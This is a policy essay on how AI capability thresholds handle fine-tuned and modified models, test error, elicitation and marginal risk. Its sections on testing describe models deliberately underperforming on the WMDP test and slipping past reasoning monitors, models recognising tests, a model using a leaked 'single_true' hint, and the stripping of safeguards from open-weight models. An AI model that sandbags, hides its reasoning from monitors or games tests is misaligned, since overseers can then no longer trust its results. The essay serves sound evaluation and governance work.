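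Epoch AI's review confirms the jump in exploitation, but not Anthropic's explanation for it. "Explicitly" is also vague, because any large collection of code includes security bugs and their fixes, so a model can learn a good deal about hacking from material that nobody chose for that purpose. Still, the explanation fits what happened when OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking. They gained little because the model's general weaknesses limited it. A model without those weaknesses could become much better at hacking without any training specific to it.

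Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a new frontier model with a leap in scores on many benchmarks, so it is not an example of a small modification. But Epoch AI found that an early internal version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Further development of one model can therefore add a lot of dangerous capability. Without a figure for the compute used between the two versions, we can't tell whether a compute threshold would have caught this gain.

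This is a problem for rules that depend on the modifier's purpose. Such a rule would have covered the version of gpt-oss trained for hacking, which hardly improved, but not a model that a company trained to be a better programming assistant and that also became better at hacking. Purpose is more informative when the dangerous ability depends on specialised knowledge, because few people unknowingly train a model on human viruses.

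A regulator could instead deal with general skills by looking at test results. If a modification substantially improved a model's performance at programming or at long independent tasks, the modifier would have to test its hacking ability too, whatever the improvement was for. Modifiers usually run programming tests anyway to find out whether their training worked, so this would add little work for those whose models had not improved much.

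### Whether removing safeguards counts as an enhancement

The easiest modifications remove a model's safeguards without adding knowledge or skill. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, reports that journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. The creator of the free software the journalists used said that people had made more than 3,500 such models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

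One view is that this is an enhancement, because the public can now get help that the released model would have refused. An ability that the model never uses is no help to a user who has no other way around the refusals. On the threat-creation questions, gpt-oss went from scoring zero to outscoring the experts, which is a very large gain if we measure only what the model will answer. The European Commission's guidelines allow for this view, because they count a modification as significant if it significantly changes a model's systemic risk, even if its capabilities stay the same.

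The opposing view is that the model already had the ability before it was modified, and the original developer should have accounted for it. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with little or no loss of general ability. The European Commission's guidelines also support this view. Safeguards don't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk. By the same reasoning, removing safeguards shouldn't be what puts a model in that category.

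Models for vetted users are a difficult case for the first view. OpenAI's Astra completes far more exploit requests for approved defenders than for ordinary users, so a benchmark-relative threshold that didn't account for the reason for the difference would register a gain of almost 90 points. Anthropic instead limited access to the whole Mythos Preview model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Both companies were deciding whom to trust with an ability they already knew about.

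Removing a model's safeguards should trigger a new assessment only if the original assessment relied on them. OpenAI relied on safeguards when it decided to release Astra to the public, so a version without them needs a separate decision about who may use it, but not new capability tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on refusals, because it has to expect somebody to remove them. If it tested the model without refusals before release, a regulator would learn almost nothing by making the creators of 3,500 altered copies repeat the tests.

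Developers have not always tested open-weight models this way. Wallace and colleagues note that reports on earlier versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Google told the Financial Times that removing safeguards is a known problem for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own models for safety before release. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its models' capabilities and does not release those it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds adequate protections. Those assessments cover modified copies only if they measured what the models could do once they stopped refusing.

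Unlearning is supposed to delete knowledge from a model, but Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning brought it back, which suggests that much of it was only hidden. Filtering the original training data is harder to undo. They report that O'Brien and colleagues needed up to 10,000 steps to restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, though even that would cost less than $100.

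A model trained on filtered data never learned the removed material, so teaching it that material both defeats a safeguard and adds a capability. The gain should be measured against the filtered model with its refusals removed. A comparison with the filtered model as released could count new compliance as part of the gain, while a comparison with a hypothetical unfiltered model would show no gain even if the modification fully restored the capability.

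## Whether tests can tell which side of a threshold a model is on

Measuring a gain against any of these baselines requires test scores, and so does applying any threshold not based on compute. Scores can mislead for four reasons. Chance affects which questions are in a test and how the model answers them. Testers may fail to draw out the model's best performance. The test may be too easy, or the model may have seen it in training. The model may also recognise the test, or do worse on it than it could. Each problem affects some kinds of threshold more than others.

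### Chance

Suppose testers put 200 questions about hazardous biology to an original model, which gets 40% right, and 200 to the modified version, which gets 47% right. Another 200 questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 0.049

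or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −3 to +17 points. The result proves neither that the modified model is better nor that the two are equally good, and nobody could say with confidence whether the gain had reached 10 points.

Random error affects benchmark-relative thresholds most because both the modified model's score and the score used for comparison contain it. A fixed threshold involves only the modified model's score, which has a standard error of about 3.5 points here. A threshold based on human performance also includes the error from testing a small group of experts.

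A test with many questions can be less precise than it looks if the questions are related. OpenAI based its 156 questions on 52 unpublished laboratory protocols, with three questions per protocol. The standard error of GPT-6 Astra's 48% score is about 4 points if the questions are unrelated, but nearly 7 points if the model always gets all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong. Asking each question several times averages out the variation in the model's answers but does not add new questions.

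Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed, but after careful checks their gains turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

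### Showing that two models are equally capable

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good and checks for evidence against that. Failing to find enough evidence does not show that the models are equally good. With 50 questions per model, a gain would have to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant, so a developer who wanted to report "no significant change" would have an incentive to use a short test.

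Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. Testers first choose a margin they would consider harmless, such as 5 points. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and need evidence to reject this. The usual method combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 5 points or more and one to rule out a fall of that size. The number of questions needed for each model is approximately

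*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

where *p* is the score expected from both models and Δ is the margin. The value 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent to 5%. The value 1.282 gives the test 80% power, which means that it has an 80% chance of succeeding if the models really are equally good. For two models near 40% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is about 1,650. OpenAI's virology test, the longest of the four it uses for its High level in biology, has 322 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple the number needed.

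A safety rule that ignores falls in capability needs only a test for a rise, which takes about 1,190 questions per model. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions far more, because the difference between their scores, and its random error, depend only on the questions that exactly one model gets right. If *d* is the share of such questions and the models are equally good, *d* replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula.

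| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Questions needed to show a difference under 5 points |
|---|---|
| 48% (independent answers) | About 1,650 |
| 30% | About 1,030 |
| 20% | About 690 |
| 10% | About 340 |

The same approach helps detect a gain. Suppose both models in the earlier example answered the same 200 questions, and the modified model corrected 20 of the original's mistakes but made 6 new ones. The difference is still 7 points, but its standard error falls to 2.5 points and the interval runs from about +2 to +12. The gain is now clearly above zero, but it could still be on either side of a 10-point threshold.

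Light fine-tuning is likely to leave most answers unchanged, so testing the original and modified models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. It doesn't reduce the number if the two models' answers are no more alike than those of unrelated models. If one model tends to be right where the other is wrong, using the same questions increases the number needed.

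A regulator could use equivalence testing to make vague terms precise, such as the "negligible" margin of error in the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test. If the regulator set the margin and required developers to show that the models were equivalent within it, a developer would gain nothing from a short test, because too few questions couldn't establish equivalence.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. Chance can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

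The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's score. Irregular, the security laboratory that tested Astra for OpenAI, set it ten long simulated attacks. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and solved six at least once. Counting a challenge as solved after any success raised each model's score by more than 30 points, about as much as the gap between the two models. The higher score is more relevant to an attacker who needs to break into a network only once.

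How refusals are scored also matters. Counting them as successes was enough to move Astra over OpenAI's cut-off for unwritten know-how. SecureBio instead excluded refused questions and reported that a pre-release version scored 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test, between OpenAI's two virology scores for Astra.

Other attempts at elicitation have added little, as OpenAI found when it trained gpt-oss for hacking. It also ran its new biology tests for the Critical level on a version of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing. That version did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) but slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes to a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Because the effects of elicitation range from below zero to more than 30 points, testers can't apply a standard correction to a weakly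 elicited score.

Even a large developer can leave simple methods out of its tests. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. A small downstream modifier would probably leave out more of these techniques.

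Weak elicitation affects fixed and population-norm thresholds most, because testers compare an understated score with an unchanged threshold. It affects benchmark-relative thresholds less, because an equal shortfall in both models' scores cancels out. However, it can still hide a gain. If fine-tuning teaches a model to use a debugger and the testers give neither version a debugger, the two scores may be the same.

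OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound that further fine-tuning, longer runs or better scaffolding might exceed. A score below a fixed threshold therefore shows only that the model stayed below it with the methods the testers tried.

### Tests that models have outgrown or already seen

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a modification that doubled its hacking ability could not raise the score. Saturation is therefore worst for benchmark-relative thresholds. The test would still correctly place Astra above a fixed cut-off of 60%, although passing an easy test may not mean that a model is dangerous.

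Test questions that appeared in training data can distort a comparison between the original and modified models in either direction. If only the modifier's data contained them, the modified model's score rises without any new ability. If the original model had memorised them, its inflated score can hide a real gain. With a fixed threshold, memorised answers mostly cause false alarms, which are safer than misses.

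Clues can also leak from the test itself. OpenAI has retired a test in which a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. The instructions did not reveal how many of the five would bind, but some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would from a software setting whose name contained "single_true".

METR has tried to stay ahead of saturation by adding harder tasks. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. With so few failures, an estimate of a model's time horizon can have almost no useful upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time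 horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Keeping tests hard enough for such models takes a lot of specialists' time. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, and at that rate of progress the best models would soon complete most of the tasks.

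METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have plenty of room to improve on tasks like these, but the results depend on human graders, who may disagree with one another.

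Equal multiples on a time-horizon scale can represent unequal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A benchmark-relative threshold set at a fixed multiple would require some models to improve much more than others to reach it.

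Errors in measuring how long people take to complete tasks create a problem for fixed thresholds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error of plausible size in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models in the same way largely cancels out when they are compared.

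### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

A model that fails a test on purpose may look exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI studied this by telling Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a modified model underperformed by that much and the original did not, a real gain of 12 points would look like a loss of about 4.

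OpenAI then used another AI model as a monitor to check the models' written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on purpose, but fewer than 11% of those that Astra failed on purpose. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring did even worse on WMDP, catching almost none of either model's deliberate failures, even when the models weren't told to hide them. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably.

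Deliberate mistakes are hard to catch partly because a model may not need to write out any reasoning to choose a wrong option. When OpenAI told Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

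A year earlier, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. A similar review would be weaker evidence about Astra, which has much more control over what it writes while reasoning.

OpenAI's experiments show that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, but they do not show that it does so on its own. When OpenAI told Astra to fail and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not tell it to avoid detection, Astra did not try to hide what it was doing. In a separate hacking test, though, simply mentioning the monitor led Astra to write much less reasoning.

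Models also recognise tests more often than they used to. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 51% at the maximum setting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

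A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so recognition mainly undermines tests of what a model tends to do. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned. Recognition undermines a capability test only if the model responds by performing worse.

Underperformance is most dangerous for fixed and population-norm thresholds, because a low score alone can keep a model below them. If the original and modified models underperform equally, the measured difference between them is still roughly right, but a modification can change how a model behaves in tests. A downstream modifier that wanted to avoid new duties could train a model to fail the tests.

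### When the evidence does not settle the question

Several of these problems affect Anthropic's threshold for AI research at once. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the earlier version of this threshold had become harder and more subjective, repeating a warning from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three models stronger than any public one. Even with this much better access, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from well below the threshold to well above it.

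A larger benchmark would not have solved this. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but no test score measures that share directly.

The threshold for novel weapons has a similar problem. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 stated "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from a biology exercise with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

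Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had. This was a fair demand, because nobody had said how many days would count as replacing a scarce expert. Even if testers had measured a rise from 8.4 to 15 days perfectly, they would not have known which side of the threshold the model was on.

### Safety margins

A safety margin makes a developer act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Stelling and colleagues recommend building margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

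The part of the margin that covers chance is easy to calculate. A developer can treat a model as over the line unless the upper end of the confidence interval for its score is below the line. Suppose the line is 60% and a model scores 55%. On a 200-question test, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 61%, so the developer has to act. On a 2,000-question test, the limit is about 57% and the developer does not have to act, which gives developers a reason to test thoroughly.

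Other allowances require more guesswork. The developer might allow 5 points for better elicitation and 12 for what somebody could gain by fine-tuning the model on scientific literature. With about 6 points for chance, these would lower the score at which the developer acts from 60% to about 37%. The original model in the earlier fine-tuning example, which scored 40%, would then have needed stronger safeguards before anyone modified it. Adding the full allowances together is cautious, since all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst at once, and it would cause many false alarms.

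Growth between tests is also hard to allow for. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months. A company that tests twice a year and considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous would therefore have to act once a model's horizon reaches about 13 hours. But this trend is across successive new models and is a poor guide to how much one round of fine-tuning can add.

Anthropic's original policy included a margin of this kind, called a "scaling buffer". A model that passed its tests was supposed to remain below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions and observations of earlier models. The company thought the risk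 was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

Later policies worked around the problem without solving it. Anthropic extended the interval between tests and kept some headroom in its assessments, then moved to written arguments about risk. Its public log of revisions up to May 2026 contains no method for predicting the buffer. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic still listed possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its argument about misalignment. Google's alert thresholds depend on a similar forecast.

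A developer can measure part of the margin instead of predicting it, as OpenAI did with its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. The capability gain measured this way can serve as the minimum allowance for later modifications, though an attacker with better data or methods could exceed it.

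## Whether the comparison point should move

A safety margin large enough for one round of fine-tuning may be too small for five. Whether a threshold detects the gain accumulated over several rounds depends on its baseline. Comparing each model with the previous release, or with the best model on the market, shows testers what is new. To measure how much the danger has grown in total, they need a fixed baseline, such as the first release or the tools of a particular year. Developers and regulators need to know both, but most rules have only one baseline.

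### Small gains that add up

Suppose a developer must repeat its full tests whenever a release scores at least 10 points higher than the previous one on a test of hazardous knowledge. It fully tests the original model, which scores 30%, and then releases five updates that each add 8 points.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over last fully tested version | Gain over original |
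|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 38% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Update 2 | 46% | 8 | 16 (new test) | 16 |
| Update 3 | 54% | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Update 4 | 62% | 8 | 16 (new test) | 32 |
| Update 5 | 70% | 8 | 8 | 40 |

The score rises by 40 points without triggering a test. If the developer compared each update with the last version it had fully tested, as Google does, it would have to test updates 2 and 4. Any release 10 or more points above the last fully tested version would then need a new test.

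Small steps are also easier to mistake for chance. On a test of 200 questions, with independent answers, the 95% interval for each 8-point gain extends more than 9 points in either direction and so includes zero. A developer that looked at one update at a time could truthfully report "no significant change" for all five. The interval for the 40-point gain is about as wide but is well above zero.

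Anthropic's "significantly more capable" trigger has a similar gap, but the company's regular risk reports limit the problem because they cover every publicly deployed model, however small its capability gain over the previous one.

### Chains of modifiers

Compute can accumulate in the same way. Suppose four companies modify a model one after another, each using a quarter as much compute as the original training. None exceeds the EU's one-third threshold, but together they use as much compute as the original training.

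The European Commission's guidelines compare the compute used for a modification with that of "the original model", but do not explain which model this is when somebody has already modified it. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each using 25% as much compute as the first model's training. If "the original model" means the first model in the chain, each company's share is 25%. If it means the model that each company received, including all earlier training, the shares fall from 25% to 20%, 17% and 14%, which makes it easier for later modifiers to stay below the one-third threshold. Four companies that each added just under a third of the growing total could more than triple the compute, since (4/3)⁴ ≈ 3.16.

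It is also unclear what happens when one company does all four rounds. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's changes add up over time. It advises companies to keep a continuous record in case the changes do add up, because the Act and the guidelines emphasise a model's whole life cycle and cumulative compute.

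The Commission's reasoning supports adding the changes together. It holds large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. The provider is no better able to foresee the combined effect of changes by four companies it may never have heard of. But a running total would be awkward, because the second company would bring the total to 50% and become a provider, although it did exactly what the first company did.

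The second company might not know about the first company's training. Orrick points out that the Act doesn't require downstream modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. It suggests a contract that requires customers to report modifications and lets the provider audit them. That could work for a licensed closed model, but a developer that added such terms to an open-weight model might lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models.

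Long chains of modified models do exist. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family relationships among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had descendants of their own. Documentation tended to be shorter in later generations and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. About a third of all the models had no model card, the document meant to describe them.

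Laufer and colleagues' data show how hard it would be to add up the compute used in a chain. They do not show that any chain has produced a dangerous model, because the study looked at descriptions of models, not compute or dangerous capabilities. Researchers are trying to work out family trees from the models themselves. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which would be false if a company fine-tuned a model privately and passed it on.

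### Marginal risk

A rule can also compare a model with everything else that is already available, including other companies' models. The difference is the model's marginal risk. The main statement of the idea comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open models add to that from existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point, and set out six steps for answering:

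1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or modified defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. One of the six, for example, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was available on the internet. In their own provisional analyses, they found that open models had clearly made it easier to create sexual images of real people without consent, but added little risk of automated searches for software flaws.

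The case for marginal risk is strongest when an attacker can easily switch to another model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one deprives researchers and defenders of its benefits and barely hinders the attacker. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 drew this criticism. The trade publication Techzine reports that the restrictions were prompted by a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which was essentially to ask it to fix some code. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Restricting Fable 5 therefore did little to protect against those flaws, though this doesn't show that Kimi could match Fable 5's other abilities.

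Marginal risk can also help decide how much testing a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

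The drawback of using the best closed models as the comparison point is that they keep improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models at the start of 2026. A model that would need the most intensive evaluation today might need only simplified tests in two years, even if it could do the same harm.

### How small additions become a large total

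Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is 1% a year, and each new release by any company raises it by a twentieth of its current level. After 15 releases, the risk has doubled, even though every company can truthfully call its own contribution small. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely.

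Two companies can share responsibility for a large increase in risk even if neither adds any risk beyond what the other's release already created. Suppose the risk is 1% if neither releases a model and 3% if one or both do. If both release, the risk triples, yet each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference while the other's remains available.

A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that neither company could have prevented this by holding back alone. That is a good reason for a company to consider its competitors when deciding what to do. But a regulator can restrict both companies, so it should consider whether their combined effect is acceptable. Marginal risk can't show this because it measures the effect of only one decision.

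The original definition does not require the baseline to move. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as the present situation, so an analyst could ask how much risk all the models released since 2023 have added in total. In their fifth step, they also consider better future defences. The problem arises when analysts use whatever is available today as the baseline and repeat the comparison after every release.

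Such findings also go out of date. The 2024 assessment of automated searches for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. By 2026, leading models could find and exploit previously unknown flaws, so an assessment from 2024 is no longer a sound basis for releasing a model.

### Clauses about competitors

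OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

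The clause affects only the safeguards, not the capability thresholds. If OpenAI measured each change against the risk that remained after a competitor's latest release, it could weaken its safeguards in several small steps and meet the first condition every time. The third condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, since each has to stay stricter than the other, but a careless third company could still lead both to weaken their safeguards.

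Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's formal commitments about competitors work in the opposite direction. If every competitor that has, or will soon have, highly capable models can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its own work if necessary. This commitment is weak because a single competitor that can't make that argument is enough to suspend it. Anthropic also promises to delay while it is clearly ahead, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't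 necessarily delay its work.

Anthropic can also use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

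Anthropic has made one promise that directly addresses the accumulation problem. It will acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic therefore can't use a model's small marginal contribution as a reason not to mention a large total risk. But the promise requires only disclosure and sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop. Unless the company uses a consistent scale, readers also won't be able to tell whether "significant" means a higher level of risk in one report than in the last.

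### When the norm rises

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition without becoming any less dangerous. The European Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time its provider notifies the Commission. Suppose one company notifies it of a leading model, and two years later another company notifies it of an equally capable model. The second company could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission could agree, even though the model would help an attacker as much as the first one would.

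If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give new and objective reasons why the model no longer presents such risk, which might include progress by competitors.

When the original model leaves the systemic-risk category, the Commission also stops presuming that a heavily modified version has systemic risk, even though the downstream modifier starts from the same dangerous abilities.

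A model does not leave the category automatically, because its provider has to make the case for an exception. If the Commission accepts the argument and the relevant facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. This could return a much-improved version of the model to the category, but not an unchanged one that has fallen behind newer models.

### Whether society adapts

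The best reply to the accumulation argument is that the danger from a model can fall even if its capabilities stay the same. Software companies repair flaws, hospitals prepare for outbreaks and people learn to distrust fake videos. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a repeating cycle in which a society assesses the risks, identifies responses, puts them into practice and measures whether they work. If this cycle is fast enough, a threshold set in 2023 could become too strict. However, the paper acknowledges that the pace of AI progress makes the cycle especially hard to carry out.

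GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the risk of misinformation today because so many stronger models are available, but that does not show that the total risk has fallen. OpenAI released the model in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to spread misinformation. Techzine now considers GPT-2 no more than a toy, but also points out that anyone can produce misinformation with far better open models stripped of their safeguards.

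There is better evidence in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws and reportedly helped foil a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, no model can use that flaw against them. The same report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report found little concrete evidence that most measures for making society more resilient work against AI risks.

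Tse and colleagues make the threshold depend on society's resilience. In their framework, a model crosses the line when its capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of its use together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and not in another. This makes sense in principle, but people everywhere can download an open-weight model, so a developer that set the threshold by its own country's resilience would underestimate the risk in countries with weaker defences.

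Someone also has to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a method that starts by defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and then identifies the capacities that should influence it. Until such measurements exist, it is too easy to claim that society has adapted. A regulator could reasonably relax the threshold for hacking if evidence showed that organisations were fixing flaws faster than models could exploit them, and leave the threshold for biological weapons unchanged.

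A staged release can give defenders time to adapt. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 before wider access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Dated baselines, running totals and repeated tests

A baseline fixed to a date, such as the AI models of 2023 in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, stays the same whatever competitors release, so the gains from many small steps all count toward the threshold.

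A baseline tied to a fixed date gets harder to test against over time. With a 2023 baseline, a trial would have to give its comparison group only the AI models of that year. Some of those models may no longer be available, and the participants may already have learned from newer ones. A company can also move the date, and Anthropic gives 2023 only as an example. Changing it to 2026 would exclude three years of progress from the measured gain.

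A running total instead measures growth from the first release. A company can easily keep one for its own models. When several companies modify a model in turn, totaling the compute requires a record from each of them. The latest company can measure the total capability gain without those records by testing its own model and the original under the same conditions, since the difference includes the effect of every modification. If the original's weights are public, it can do this without anyone's permission.

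A 10-point threshold measured from the original model could seem unfair to a company that adds 2 points after earlier modifiers have added 9, because the rule would apply to that company and not to the earlier ones. To respect the AI Act's general limit on a modifier's duties, a regulator could require the last company to report the total gain but document only its own training. Somebody would still have to decide who pays for a full assessment if the total is too high.

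Periodic full re-testing doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. It would also detect gains from better scaffolding, which neither a compute total nor a comparison under old test conditions would show. But if a developer released an 8-point update every month and tested twice a year, its model could gain 40 points before the next full test. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend re-testing the affected parts of an assessment after any material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. They also want developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different release threshold.

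Re-testing is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. A developer that finds its closed model has crossed a threshold can restrict access that day. If the weights are already public, the developer can warn people and help strengthen defences, but it can't recall the copies. An assessment of an open-weight model before release therefore has to allow for several rounds of modification by different people.
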